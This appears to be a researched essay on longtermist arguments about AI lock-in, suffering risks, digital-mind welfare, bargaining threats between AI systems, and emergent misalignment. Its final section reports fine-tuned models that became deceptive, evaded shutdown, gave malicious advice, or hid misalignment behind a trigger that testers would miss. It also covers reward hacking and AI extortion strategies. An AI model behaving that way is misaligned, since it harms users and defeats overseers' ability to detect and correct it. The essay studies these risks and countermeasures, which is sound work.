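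Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to eventually rule the world if developers never learn to give AI the goals they intend. Their view implies that human politics probably won't continue as before, whether or not developers solve this problem. This conclusion seems hasty, because many imperfectly controlled systems might coexist instead, with no group or goal dominant for long.

Early claims on resources in space could fix the distribution of power even if no one ruled the world. According to Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, a country or company that seized unowned resources in the solar system might gain a billion times the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun. It could then outgrow everyone else without fighting them, turning a temporary technological lead into a permanent one.

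If star systems beyond our own are easy to defend, whoever gets to them first can keep them. A "finders keepers" rule would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. MacAskill thinks settlement could begin surprisingly soon after advanced AI, because sending small, very fast spacecraft to every star in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would probably take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. But he concedes that defenders in the past never kept the advantage for long before someone invented a way round their defences, as happened with castles and trenches.

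### What is possible and what is likely

Finnveden and colleagues mostly make claims about what is possible. They are especially confident that AI could keep a civilisation stable on Earth for millions of years, since this is compatible with complete stagnation. They think stability for trillions of years is more likely than not to be feasible, unless aliens interfere. These claims assume that the institution already dominates the world economically and militarily, or that most of the world's powers have agreed to set it up.

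They discuss only briefly whether anyone would do this. They note that some past dictators seem to have wanted lasting influence, and that people with better motives might want to protect human rights or ban certain weapons for good. If there is some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, a civilisation that lasts long enough will almost certainly enter one. This is a good argument that lock-in will happen eventually, but no reason to expect it this century. They also accept that people might be unwilling to build an institution they couldn't later change, and that most people's values might converge after enough reflection. If values did converge, it would matter much less who was in charge at the start.

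MacAskill makes the bolder claim that events in our lifetimes are reasonably likely to have effects of this kind. He thinks advanced AI will probably arrive this century and will more likely than not set off explosive technological progress. He thinks this could easily turn one country's small lead into dominance. People in power have usually tried to stay there, and he expects them to do so again with better technology. He expects the variance in the value of the future (roughly, how widely the possible outcomes are spread) to fall by about a third this century, and he attributes most of that fall to something other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

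MacAskill also thinks that lock-in can begin before anyone has the technology to complete it. A government that is secure for 10 years could use them to secure the next 20, and those to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Even if each stage carried a 10% risk of collapse, a government whose stages kept doubling in length would have about a 35% chance of surviving ten of them, which would take it past 10,000 years. But this assumes that a regime can keep doubling its period of security, which no regime in history has done for long. The argument therefore depends on whether AI removes the causes of collapse that Finnveden and colleagues list.

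Holden Karnofsky argued in a series of essays that this century could be the most important in history, but he named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he describes his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* is far more thorough, but much of it is about machines that nobody has built yet.

### What work on AI might be worth

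Greaves and MacAskill estimate the value of work on AI much as they do the value of preventing pandemics. They assume that AI has at least a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe as bad as human extinction, or worse, within a century, and that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would eliminate at least 1% of this risk. That spending would therefore reduce existential risk by one in 100,000, an average of one in a trillion for each $100.

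On their main estimate of 10^24 future beings, this makes $100 worth a trillion lives. On the low estimate it is worth a million, and on the restricted estimate 100. Bednets save 0.025 lives for the same money, so work on AI is worth 4,000 times as much even on the restricted estimate, where finding the remaining asteroids and preventing pandemics both fell short of bednets.

The 0.1% is better supported than the 1%. Greaves and MacAskill meant it to be cautious, and they cite a survey in which 352 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for the existential risk from human-level AI, which is fifty times as high. For the 1%, they offer only their own judgment from 2021, when by their account only one major foundation had AI risk as a key focus, and that foundation spent less than $30 million a year on it.

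The calculation also treats every AI catastrophe as at least as bad as extinction. That is easy to accept if a takeover kills everyone and leaves nothing conscious behind, but much harder if the takeover leads to a vast population of digital minds with good lives. This is one reason MacAskill's point about comparing civilisations matters here.

### Is our time so unusual?

Even if AI will one day fix the long-run future, people alive today may not be the ones who should spend their money on steering it. They could invest the money and let someone better informed decide how to use it later. At a real return of 5% a year, a fund would be about 17,000 times larger after 200 years.

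MacAskill himself once made this case. In a 2019 forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, he remarked that many longtermists he knew would probably put the chance that this is the most influential century ever above 30%, although longtermism doesn't imply such a high chance. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) argued that if humanity settles the stars, we are probably not among the most influential people who will ever live. By influence he means how much expected good someone can do by spending a given sum directly rather than investing it.

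MacAskill begins with base rates. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, and you know nothing else about your place among them, the chance that you are one of the million most influential is one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion are to come, it is one in 100 million. Raising that to 1 in 10 would take evidence about ten million times more likely if you are one of the million than if you are not. A randomised trial that only just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance provides evidence about 3 times more likely if its hypothesis is true than if it is false. The arguments about AI and lock-in are informal and mostly concern things that haven't happened yet, so he doubts that they could be nearly strong enough.

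He also thinks we should be suspicious of the conclusion that we live at the most important moment in history, just as we should suspect a faked shuffle if someone shuffles a pack of cards and then deals it in perfect order. It is more likely that we have reasoned badly. People think more about what is happening around them than about what will happen in a thousand years, and they have overestimated the importance of their own time before. More than two thousand years ago, the Chinese philosopher Li Si urged his ruler to unify the world because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

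MacAskill also argues that influence has been growing. An educated European in 1600 believed in werewolves, accepted slavery and knew nothing about most existential risks. We would prefer that this person had left their money to us. Later generations will presumably know more than we do about ethics as well as science, and may wish that we had left our money to them.

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that MacAskill is discussing a different claim from the one Parfit and others made. They thought this was a decisive time because humanity might not survive it. MacAskill's version assumes that humanity does survive and goes on to fill the galaxy. If we knew his version to be true, preventing extinction this century wouldn't be urgent.

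The assumption affects the calculation. Let N be the number of people still to come, in millions. If we are unsure of N, the chance of being among the million most influential is the average of 1/N across the possibilities, which can differ greatly from 1 divided by the average of N. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last, and a 90% chance of a trillion trillion people. Dividing 1 by the average of N gives roughly one in a million trillion. But the average of 1/N is about 1 in 77,000, more than ten trillion times as high, because the 10% chance alone contributes 0.1 ÷ 7,700.

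Mogensen is right about the arithmetic, but 1 in 77,000 is still a low starting point. Raising it to 1 in 10 would take evidence with a Bayes factor of about 8,500. His correction helps much more if we ask about generations instead of individuals. If there is a 10% chance that ours is the last generation, there is at least a 10% chance that it is the most influential one left, because there would be no others.

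Mogensen also doubts that the growth of influence is a reason to wait. MacAskill compares what people could do by spending money directly in 1600 with what they can do now. But we are choosing between spending and investing, and investing may have become more valuable too. If the value of both had grown at the same rate, the trend would give us no reason to prefer either. The distinction between them is also unclear. All work intended to improve the far future is in one sense investment, yet MacAskill counts reducing existential risk as spending and recruiting more altruists as investing.

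The case for waiting also depends on someone being free to act later. If a misaligned AI or a permanent dictatorship took control in 2060, a fund set up for the philanthropists of 2200 would be useless. But if people in 2200 could still undo whatever we had fixed in place, it would never have been a persistent state, and we would have less influence over the far future than the AI calculation suggests. So lock-in gives us a reason to act early only if it lasts and would happen before a wiser generation could deal with it.

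MacAskill accepted in 2020 that what matters in practice is how we compare with people to whom we could pass resources, perhaps those of the next thousand years. He thought the signs of an unusual period, such as rapid economic growth and a civilisation confined to one planet, would apply for centuries. His 2025 essay doesn't return to this argument, but if lock-in is reasonably likely within our lifetimes, the next few centuries are not all alike. The essay describes the mechanisms of lock-in in more detail than he had before, but its arguments are still informal, and he had said that informal arguments couldn't overcome such long odds.

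### How soon might it happen?

Much therefore depends on when advanced AI arrives. In August 2025, the Forethought essay cited forecasts from Metaculus, a prediction website, that gave a 77% chance of AI with human-level general abilities by 2045, on one definition, and a 90% chance by 2100.

People who expect a fast transition usually think AI will take over the work of improving AI, so each advance will speed up the next. Those who give more weight to the recent record of the whole economy think a slower transition is more likely. MacAskill pointed out in 2020 that growth in the most advanced economies seemed to be slowing, and that falling birth rates might slow it further. By 2025 he thought it more likely than not that advanced AI would lead to explosive growth.

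Lock-in won't necessarily happen when advanced AI arrives. Finnveden and colleagues say developing AI stable enough to preserve an institution might take extra time. MacAskill thinks the point of no return could come before advanced AI arrives, if a government is already secure enough to control what AI developers do next. A donor who expects lock-in within ten years has little reason to save for the next century, while one who expects it in the 2090s has time to pay for research first.

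## How does a suffering risk differ from an extinction risk?

If advanced AI locks in the long-run future, the result could be much worse than an empty universe. Extinction would prevent all the good that later lives might have contained. A suffering risk (or "s-risk") is a risk of severe suffering on a scale far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far. One disaster could cause both extinction and vast suffering, but work that makes extinction less likely can leave the risk of vast suffering unchanged or slightly increase it.

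### Scope and severity

The usual starting point is the grid in Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which classifies risks by scope and severity. Scope is the size of the population at risk, and runs from personal through local and global to "trans-generational" (numerous generations) and "pan-generational" (all or almost all future generations). Severity is how badly the outcome would affect that population, and can be imperceptible, endurable or crushing. A crushing outcome kills people or permanently and drastically lowers their quality of life. Among personal risks, losing one hair is imperceptible, having a car stolen is endurable, and dying in a car crash is crushing, while genocide is a crushing risk that is local in scope.

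Existential risks are at least pan-generational and at least crushing, a part of the grid that includes human extinction. Bostrom's earlier version of the grid, in *Existential Risks*, had only three sizes of population and two levels of harm, and counted a ten-year empire as endurable. On the later grid, a short-lived global tyranny is crushing, and falls short of an existential risk only because it ends.

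In a footnote, Bostrom extended both axes. He added a "hellish" level of severity, because some theories of value allow for lives much worse than no life. He also added a "cosmic" scope, for disasters that would stop intelligent or self-aware beings from arising anywhere in the part of the universe that events on Earth could ever affect. He then set both possibilities aside.

In a talk published as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), Max Daniel rated suffering risks as having the largest scope and the greatest severity. He called them the worst existential risks, though he went on to qualify this. The centre is a research group that mainly aims to reduce such risks. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* describes a risk of the same hellish severity but only trans-generational scope.

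Neither position fits perfectly. A cosmic disaster in Bostrom's sense prevents minds from arising, whereas vast suffering requires a great many minds. Not everyone has to suffer, either. A billion wretched planets among a trillion happy ones would be enough, because the criterion is the total amount of suffering rather than the share of the population that suffers.

### Two definitions

Under Daniel's definition, a suffering risk must involve severe suffering of cosmic extent, far more than has occurred in Earth's history. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016, last edited 2019), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor instead apply the term to events that would cause suffering in "cosmically significant amounts" compared with the future suffering we already expect. They include only suffering that our actions could affect, because suffering in places nobody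 can reach might otherwise make everything we could prevent look trivial.

An event can be a suffering risk on one definition but not the other. Suppose all the suffering on Earth so far amounts to one unit, and we expect a million units of future suffering that we could do something about. An event that would add 1,000 units is a suffering risk on Daniel's definition, because that is a thousand times as much suffering as there has been on Earth so far. It probably isn't one on Althaus and Gloor's, because it would add only 0.1% to the million units we expect.

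The two tests can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose we are so confident in later generations that we expect only a hundredth of a unit. An event that would add half a unit is then fifty times as bad as everything we expected. The event passes the relative test, at least if we read that test literally, but fails Daniel's.

A stricter definition requires the suffering to be both astronomical and large compared with the amount we expect. This is useful in practice because every suffering risk would then be significant to someone trying to reduce the total. But it makes the label depend on our forecasts. If we came to expect more suffering in the future, the 1,000-unit event might no longer count as a suffering risk, although it would be just as terrible for its victims. Daniel's definition therefore seems better for describing outcomes, while the relative comparison seems better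 for deciding which outcomes deserve the most attention.

Factory farming today is not a suffering risk in Daniel's sense. He thinks it is roughly severe enough, but far too small in scope.

### Suffering with and without extinction

Each combination of extinction and vast suffering is possible.

| | Vast suffering | No vast suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity dies out | A misaligned AI kills everyone and runs countless simulations of minds in distress | A pandemic kills everyone |
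| Humanity survives | People settle other planets and take factory farming with them | People settle other planets and live well there |

Human extinction would not necessarily end suffering. A pandemic that killed everyone might end it, if we leave other animals aside. But an AI that replaced us could create digital minds for its own purposes, and those minds could suffer.

Bostrom might not classify that outcome as extinction, because he uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originated on Earth, which could include the AI. He would presumably call it a "flawed realisation", in which intelligent life develops the most advanced technology but irreversibly wastes most of its potential. His other three classes of existential risk are premature extinction, permanent stagnation below that level of technology, and the later ruin of a civilisation that began well. Longtermists who care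 only about valuable successors would still say that humanity had died out.

### Which suffering risks are existential risks?

An existential catastrophe by definition destroys most of humanity's potential, which an event that causes vast suffering might not do. Althaus and Gloor imagine a future that contains 10^35 happy individuals, and an event that would create 10^25 unhappy ones. The unhappy individuals would outnumber everyone alive today by more than a thousand trillion to one, but they would be only about one in ten billion of the future population. Althaus and Gloor call this a suffering risk but not an existential risk, except perhaps in the weak sense that the future would be better if those individuals were happy too.

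In Daniel's less lopsided example, a quarter of the universe is full of suffering and the other three quarters are full of happiness. Someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering could say that humanity had fulfilled its potential, while someone who thinks no amount of happiness could make up for so much misery would say that it had failed. *S-risk FAQ* (Baumann, 2017) describes two views. If "potential" means the potential for a future without severe suffering, every suffering risk is also an existential risk. If a civilisation could fulfil its potential with a great deal of suffering in it, some suffering risks are not existential.

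This is partly a dispute about a word. Both sides can agree about what would happen, and that preventing the suffering would be good, all else being equal. But the word can affect what people work on. Althaus and Gloor complain that "existential risk" lumps vast suffering together with extinction, and that many people use it to mean extinction alone. Anyone who looked only for threats to humanity's potential could overlook the 10^25 unhappy individuals.

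### Incidental, agential and natural

Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, divides suffering risks by how the suffering would come about. The suffering is incidental when it is a by-product of people or machines pursuing some other goal. They may be indifferent to it, or dislike it but be unwilling to make the sacrifices needed to avoid it. Factory farming is a smaller-scale example, because the cheapest way to produce meat happens to be miserable for the animals. Scientists might also run painful experiments on huge numbers of digital minds. Baumann also includes suffering caused for entertainment, as when crowds watched gladiators fight. Today's violent video games are harmless to their characters only because the characters can't feel anything.

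Suffering is agential when someone inflicts it deliberately. The motive might be sadism, hatred of another group or a desire for revenge. In a war, one side might also threaten to cause terrible suffering to make the other give in. Baumann thinks these dangers are greater when powerful people are narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic.

Daniel's example from the television series *Black Mirror* is harder to classify. An operator wants a digital copy of a woman's mind to run her owner's house. The copy refuses, so he speeds up time for her, and she endures many months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Daniel uses the story to show that severe suffering doesn't require evil intent, since the operator doesn't value her suffering for its own sake. But he does intend her to suffer, because his method wouldn't work otherwise, whereas a farmer's business would work just as well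 if the hens felt no pain. The operator therefore seems closer to Baumann's agential type, which also includes people who carry out threats.

The distinction affects what might reduce suffering. If technology makes painless alternatives cheap enough, much incidental suffering could disappear even if nobody becomes kinder. Baumann points out that this argument does not apply to suffering caused by malice or escalating conflict.

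Natural suffering happens without any powerful agent being involved. Most sentient beings on Earth are wild animals, and many of them suffer from hunger, disease, injury and predators. If life were like this on very many planets, that would be a natural suffering risk, though strictly the suffering would already exist and the risk would be that we might fail to reduce it. If people made other planets habitable and spread wild animals to them, Baumann would call the resulting suffering incidental rather than natural. He worries less about natural suffering risks than about the other types, because we have seen no sign of life elsewhere and he knows of little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on that scale.

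Baumann offers his examples as informed guesses. He thinks that together they might account for only a small fraction of the danger, because we may be unable to foresee the rest, just as medieval scholars could hardly have anticipated the atomic bomb.

### An example with three outcomes

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely suffering risks or extinction risks are. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that suffering risks are about as probable as extinction risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* says the worst suffering risks seem much less likely than extinction. Both could be right, because the second claim is only about the worst suffering risks.

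The following numbers are purely illustrative.

| Outcome | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 20% | 0 |
| A good future | 75% | +100 |
| A terrible future | 5% | −100 |

The expected value is 75 − 5 = 70. Suppose a stockpile of vaccines lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point and doesn't change the relative odds of good and terrible futures if we survive. Good futures are fifteen times as likely as terrible ones, so the chance of a good future rises by 0.9375 percentage points and the chance of a terrible one by 0.0625. The expected value rises by 0.9375 − 0.0625 = 0.875.

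Moving one percentage point of probability out of the terrible future raises the expected value by 1 if it goes to extinction and by 2 if it goes to the good future. Per percentage point, preventing the terrible future is therefore better than preventing extinction, even though this example gives suffering no extra weight.

A donor might still do better to prevent extinction, because it is four times as likely in this example. If a given sum could remove a tenth of either risk, spending it on preventing extinction would gain 1.75, while turning a tenth of the terrible futures into good ones would gain 1. The better choice depends on how many percentage points the money could take off each risk, and the example does not include costs.

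Eliminating the risk of extinction and changing nothing else would also raise the probability of the terrible future from 5% to 6.25%. Althaus and Gloor compare this to buying lottery tickets, some of which have horrible prizes. In the example, preventing extinction is still well worthwhile, because the average future in which we survive is worth 87.5. If the terrible future were worth −1,500 instead of −100, that average would be zero, so the conclusion depends heavily on how we weigh suffering against happiness.

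Bostrom's rule of thumb for reducing existential risk, which he calls "maxipok", misses some of these differences. The rule is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. If the terrible future is an existential catastrophe, that probability stays at 75% when we move a point from the terrible future to extinction, so by the rule we have achieved nothing. Also by the rule, turning a point of extinction into a good future is as valuable as turning a point of the terrible future into a good one, although the first gains 1 and the second gains 2. Bostrom does acknowledge that one existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain.

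Concern about suffering does not imply that people should want extinction to become more likely. In the example, a general increase in extinction risk would mostly replace good futures, a loss of 0.875 for each percentage point. Althaus and Gloor, who put suffering first, recommend close cooperation with people working to prevent extinction.

But the two groups may want to fund different projects. Daniel thinks that disaster shelters and protection against pandemics, like the vaccine stockpile, make survival more likely but leave what happens afterwards roughly unchanged. Althaus and Gloor think shelters might make the average future worse, if the survivors rebuilt a civilisation with worse values and fiercer arms races. They expect that efforts to make the world more stable would help with both aims.

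Some AI safety work could also reduce both risks, though a given project may be much more useful for one than the other. Daniel gives the toy example of a superintelligent AI that always shuts down after 1,000 years. The shutdown would do little to prevent extinction, since the AI would have plenty of time to kill everyone, but it would stop any suffering the AI caused from lasting millions of years. The Center on Long-Term Risk guide adds that getting AI to do what people intend seems neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent suffering risks from AI. A cruel ruler could use an obedient system to cause suffering, and a disobedient system might have no use for minds that can suffer.

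## How could advanced AI cause suffering on a vast scale, and what might prevent it?

There are four main proposals for how advanced AI could cause suffering on a vast scale. Developers might create huge numbers of digital minds and treat them badly. Powerful AI systems might fight or blackmail one another. A person or an AI might want others to suffer. Developers might also give an AI goals that are close to human values but not quite the same. None of these has happened on that scale, so the evidence consists of expert opinion, game theory and small experiments on chatbots.

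### Digital minds and their welfare

Once a company has trained an AI system, it can copy the system cheaply and run as many copies as its computers allow. If the system could suffer and usually did, so would the copies. This could happen without anyone intending it. In his talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Daniel imagined that the first conscious systems couldn't use written language, so their developers might make them suffer without noticing. Today's chatbots can write, but they learned to do so from people, who constantly describe their feelings, so a chatbot's statement that it is or isn't in pain is weak evidence either way.

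Daniel also suggested that a misaligned AI could simulate conscious beings to work out how likely it was to meet aliens, or run worker programs that learned from something like pain, much as people learn not to touch a hot plate.

Experts disagree about whether and when any computer will be conscious. In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people, mostly AI specialists, philosophers, forecasters and researchers on digital minds, for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). They asked about computer systems with subjective experience and at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare. The median answers were a 90% chance that such systems are possible in principle, and a 20% chance that one will exist by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

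Participants expected the number of digital minds to grow quickly. Caviola and Saad asked them to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. On that assumption, the median estimates implied that digital minds would have the combined welfare capacity of a billion people within five years of the first one's creation.

They were less pessimistic about how those minds would fare. The median rating for total welfare after ten years was 5 on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), although a fifth of the 52 people who answered expected it to be negative on balance. Optimists pointed out that developers could design digital minds to enjoy their work, and that happier systems might be more productive and sell better. Pessimists expected developers to care mainly about usefulness, and worried that training itself might be painful.

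Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. This may not have affected the forecast dates much. In a larger and more representative survey of AI researchers, which Caviola also worked on, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience by 2050, as did the median member of the American public. But this agreement is weak evidence when nobody knows what makes a brain conscious. Much depends on whether computational functionalism is true. This is the view that running the right computation is enough for a mind, whatever the hardware. One participant thought that consciousness was tied to brain waves, which AI systems lack. If that is right, these systems would not suffer, however many there were.

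The most direct countermeasure is not to create such minds until we understand them better. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed a global moratorium, until 2050, on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. Caviola and Saad asked about a moratorium until 2040, and only 8 of the 65 people who answered thought it would be bad. But they told participants to ignore whether anyone could enforce it, and enforcement is most of the difficulty.

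Participants were split over whether people would create digital minds on purpose. The median estimate was that 37% of them would be intentional, in which case a ban on deliberate attempts would miss most of them. A ban on accidental creation would have to cover any system that might turn out to be conscious, which could include much ordinary AI development. Some participants also feared that digital minds might arrive suddenly and in huge numbers after a pause, because far more computing power would be available by then.

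AI companies had done little about the problem by August 2025. According to Caviola and Saad, Anthropic had started a research programme on model welfare and published welfare assessments in one model's technical report. They knew of no other leading AI company that had publicly acknowledged that digital minds might arise on the present course, and of no government with a plan for them.

Protecting digital minds could also make it harder to control them. Developers may want to monitor AI systems, alter their memories and shut them down, all of which might harm a conscious system. But a system that shares our aims needs less coercion, and tools for examining a model's internal states could help detect distress as well as danger. Participants were asked whether AI safety and the welfare of digital minds would mostly conflict or mostly support each other, and their median answer was exactly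 halfway between the two.

### Threats between powerful systems

Most wars cause suffering that neither side wants for its own sake. Threats are more worrying in one respect, because they work better the more the target would hate the outcome. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an article on threats as a source of suffering risks, gives a simple example in which Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but would cost her $500 to press, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000.

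If Bob thinks there is more than a 10% chance that Alice will carry out her threat, paying costs him less on average than refusing. If she always carries it out when he refuses, she gains $1,000 when he pays and loses $500 when he doesn't, so she comes out ahead on average as long as the chance that he pays is more than one third.

Alice gains nothing from destroying Bob's money, and once he has refused, pressing the button would only cost her $500. He therefore has reason to call her bluff unless she has bound herself to press it. People find it hard to bind themselves like this, but advanced AI systems might find it much easier because they might be able to inspect each other's code and see what the other will do. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that this could make aggressive commitments more credible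 and therefore more attractive, though it could also let cooperative systems verify each other's promises.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the same reasoning to moral values, using an example in which Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't care at all. Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she will spend on things he considers worthless. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never existed. If they had traded instead, both would have been glad of the deal. Alice has no other reason to hurt the animals, so they are in danger only because Bob cares about them. A powerful AI could make the same threat with digital minds, creating as many victims as it needed.

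Even a few threats, if carried out, could outweigh a great deal of good. Suppose a civilisation spends 98% of its resources on good things and 2% on carrying out threats, and each unit spent on threats does fifty times as much harm as a unit spent on good things does good. The total is 98 − 100 = −2, slightly worse than nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that bad things might count for this much more because suffering matters more than happiness, or because suffering takes fewer resources to produce.

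Highly intelligent agents might still carry out threats, even though doing so is wasteful for both sides, because intelligence alone doesn't settle how two agents should divide a prize. In its April 2026 research agenda on bargaining, the Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, before either can see that the other has done the same. Each could promise to back down if the other turned out to have made an incompatible demand, but then each would have a reason to make a high demand and wait for the other to back down.

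A law against threats might help, but Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that all the parties would agree to one, or that it would last. They also admit that they haven't studied the subject closely. They say there is very little public writing on threats because learning about the topic can sometimes make threats more likely. That is a sensible reason not to publish, but it means outsiders have little to check.

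### Making failed bargains less costly

AI systems that can't always reach agreement could still agree in advance to make failure less harmful. Suppose two systems fail to agree 10% of the time, and each side loses 10 units when they do. Each side then expects to lose 1 unit per negotiation. If both agree in advance to limit the loss from failure to 1 unit, each expects to lose 0.1, provided they bargain exactly as before. They don't have to agree on what a fair deal would be. Game theorists call such an arrangement a safe Pareto improvement, meaning that it leaves every party at least as well off, however they would have bargained without it.

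*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces the idea with a story about two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each can either send an army to claim it or hold back. If both send armies, they go to war and each gets −3. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 1. Each country's parliament leaves the decision to a commission of experts and can't predict what they will do.

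The parliaments could instead tell their commissions not to raise an army. Each commission may send its country's leader to claim the desert, or send nobody, and its parliament will reward it as if a clash between two leaders were as bad as a war. The commissions then face the same choice as before, with the same rewards, so whenever both would have sent armies, both now send leaders, and the countries get 1 each instead of −3. Each country gives this instruction only if the other does too, because otherwise the other could send an army and win easily.

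If each commission would have claimed the desert a quarter of the time, the countries would have gone to war one time in sixteen, and the new instructions would raise each country's average result from 0.75 to 1. But the parliaments don't need to know these odds, because neither country does worse under the new instructions, whatever the odds are.

The argument assumes that the commissions will bargain in exactly the same way in two games with the same structure. This condition is hard to meet. The commissions would have to fear a harmless clash between leaders as much as a war, and the parliaments, which know the clash is harmless, would have to avoid exploiting this by choosing more aggressive experts.

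In the numerical example, suppose one AI keeps its promise and bargains as if it would lose 10 units if negotiations failed, while the other takes into account that it would now lose only 1 and demands more. The first may give up almost 10 units to avoid losing 1. So before joining, each side will want to know how the other would have bargained without the arrangement. Neither can observe this, because once both have joined, that bargaining never happens.

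"As before" also has more than one meaning. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes an AI that demands 60% of a prize whether or not its counterpart joins the arrangement, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that the counterpart wouldn't join. The AI doesn't punish its counterpart for joining, but the prospect of a less harmful failure has still led it to demand more. Some researchers think a counterpart should insist on ruling this out too, though the centre finds the argument for that less clear.

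Even two honest parties might propose different safe Pareto improvements and haggle over which to adopt. Anthony DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé have described conditions under which each party would prefer to join the same one. Their result requires, among other things, that the parties commit independently and can verify how each other's programs would have acted in other circumstances. The centre is now studying how many of these conditions it can relax.

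A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. Bob could build an AI that cares about animals, and slightly more about something pointless, such as nobody painting a certain rock green. If painting the rock takes no more resources than hurting animals, Alice will do better to threaten to paint the rock, and no animal will suffer if she carries out the threat. But Bob's AI must give in to these threats about as often as it would have given in to threats against animals. If it gives in less often, Alice will go back to threatening animals, and if it gives in more often, Bob will lose more to extortion than before.

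Recent work has extended safe Pareto improvements to more situations. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, consider a version of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A crash is worth −9 to each. In the game they propose as a replacement, the players write down their moves, reveal them, and then act and pay each other according to a contract they have already signed. The outcome corresponding to a crash is now worth −2, and every other outcome is at least as good for both players as before. In tests on randomly generated games, allowing such payments made safe Pareto improvements considerably more common.

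Sauerberg and Oesterheld still assume that players will treat equivalent games alike, and *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) relies on essentially the same assumptions as Oesterheld and Conitzer. The mathematics therefore shows how much the parties could gain if they treated equivalent games alike. Whether real AI systems would do so is a separate and harder question.

### Malice in people and machines

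Some people want others to suffer, and a sadistic ruler with obedient AI could stay in power indefinitely. The best protection is probably to stop anyone from gaining that much power, which MacAskill also lists among the promising ways to improve the long-run future.

Daniel thought in 2017 that malice was only a tiny part of the problem. He considered it very unlikely that people would intentionally create large numbers of suffering AIs, or that they would create an AI whose ultimate goal was suffering. More recent experiments suggest that developers could give an AI malicious traits without meaning to.

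The best-known experiment comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page summarises. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several language models, which means they trained finished models a little further, using examples in which the model wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. Afterwards, on subjects unrelated to code, the models asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, though every model behaved well some of the time. In a follow-up that *Nature* published in 2026, Betley and colleagues report misaligned responses in as many as 50% of cases.

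The flawed code alone wasn't enough to cause this. When Betley and colleagues changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the broader misbehaviour didn't appear. The effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about the character of whoever is writing the code. In another version, the models learned to write insecure code only when a trigger was present, and they were misaligned only then. A developer who tested such a model without knowing the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

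Milder training data can have similar effects. Mia Taylor and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, on over a thousand examples of "reward hacking", in which a model exploits flaws in how it is graded instead of doing the task properly. The tasks were small and harmless, such as writing poetry, but the model then fantasised about establishing a dictatorship, evaded shutdown and encouraged users to poison their husbands. Anders Cairns Woodruff fine-tuned the same model on unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture, and it then gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on the original tests.

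The Center on Long-Term Risk explains such results in terms of personas, which are bundles of traits that tend to occur together. On this account, a model that learns one trait of an unpleasant character may pick up the others. The centre is most concerned about traits such as spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness.

In 2025, Daniel Tan and colleagues tested a simple countermeasure called inoculation prompting. While training a model on examples with an unwanted trait, they add an instruction that asks for that trait, then remove the instruction when the model is in use. In a toy version, the training answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters, and the instruction told the model that it always spoke Spanish. Without the instruction, the trained model still wrote in capitals, but in English. This is probably because the instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so training put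 less pressure on the model to change its general habits. The method also reduced emergent misalignment, and the centre reports that Anthropic has used it successfully against misalignment caused by reward hacking.

Later experiments found limits to inoculation prompting. Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke showed in 2026 that a model can tie everything it learns to the exact wording of the training prompt, so wanted traits fade along with unwanted ones once the prompt is removed. When they varied the wording, the wanted traits came back, but so did more of the unwanted ones. Kajetan Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that prompts similar to the inoculation prompt could still bring out the unwanted trait. They reduced this leakage by training on some safe examples under ordinary prompts.

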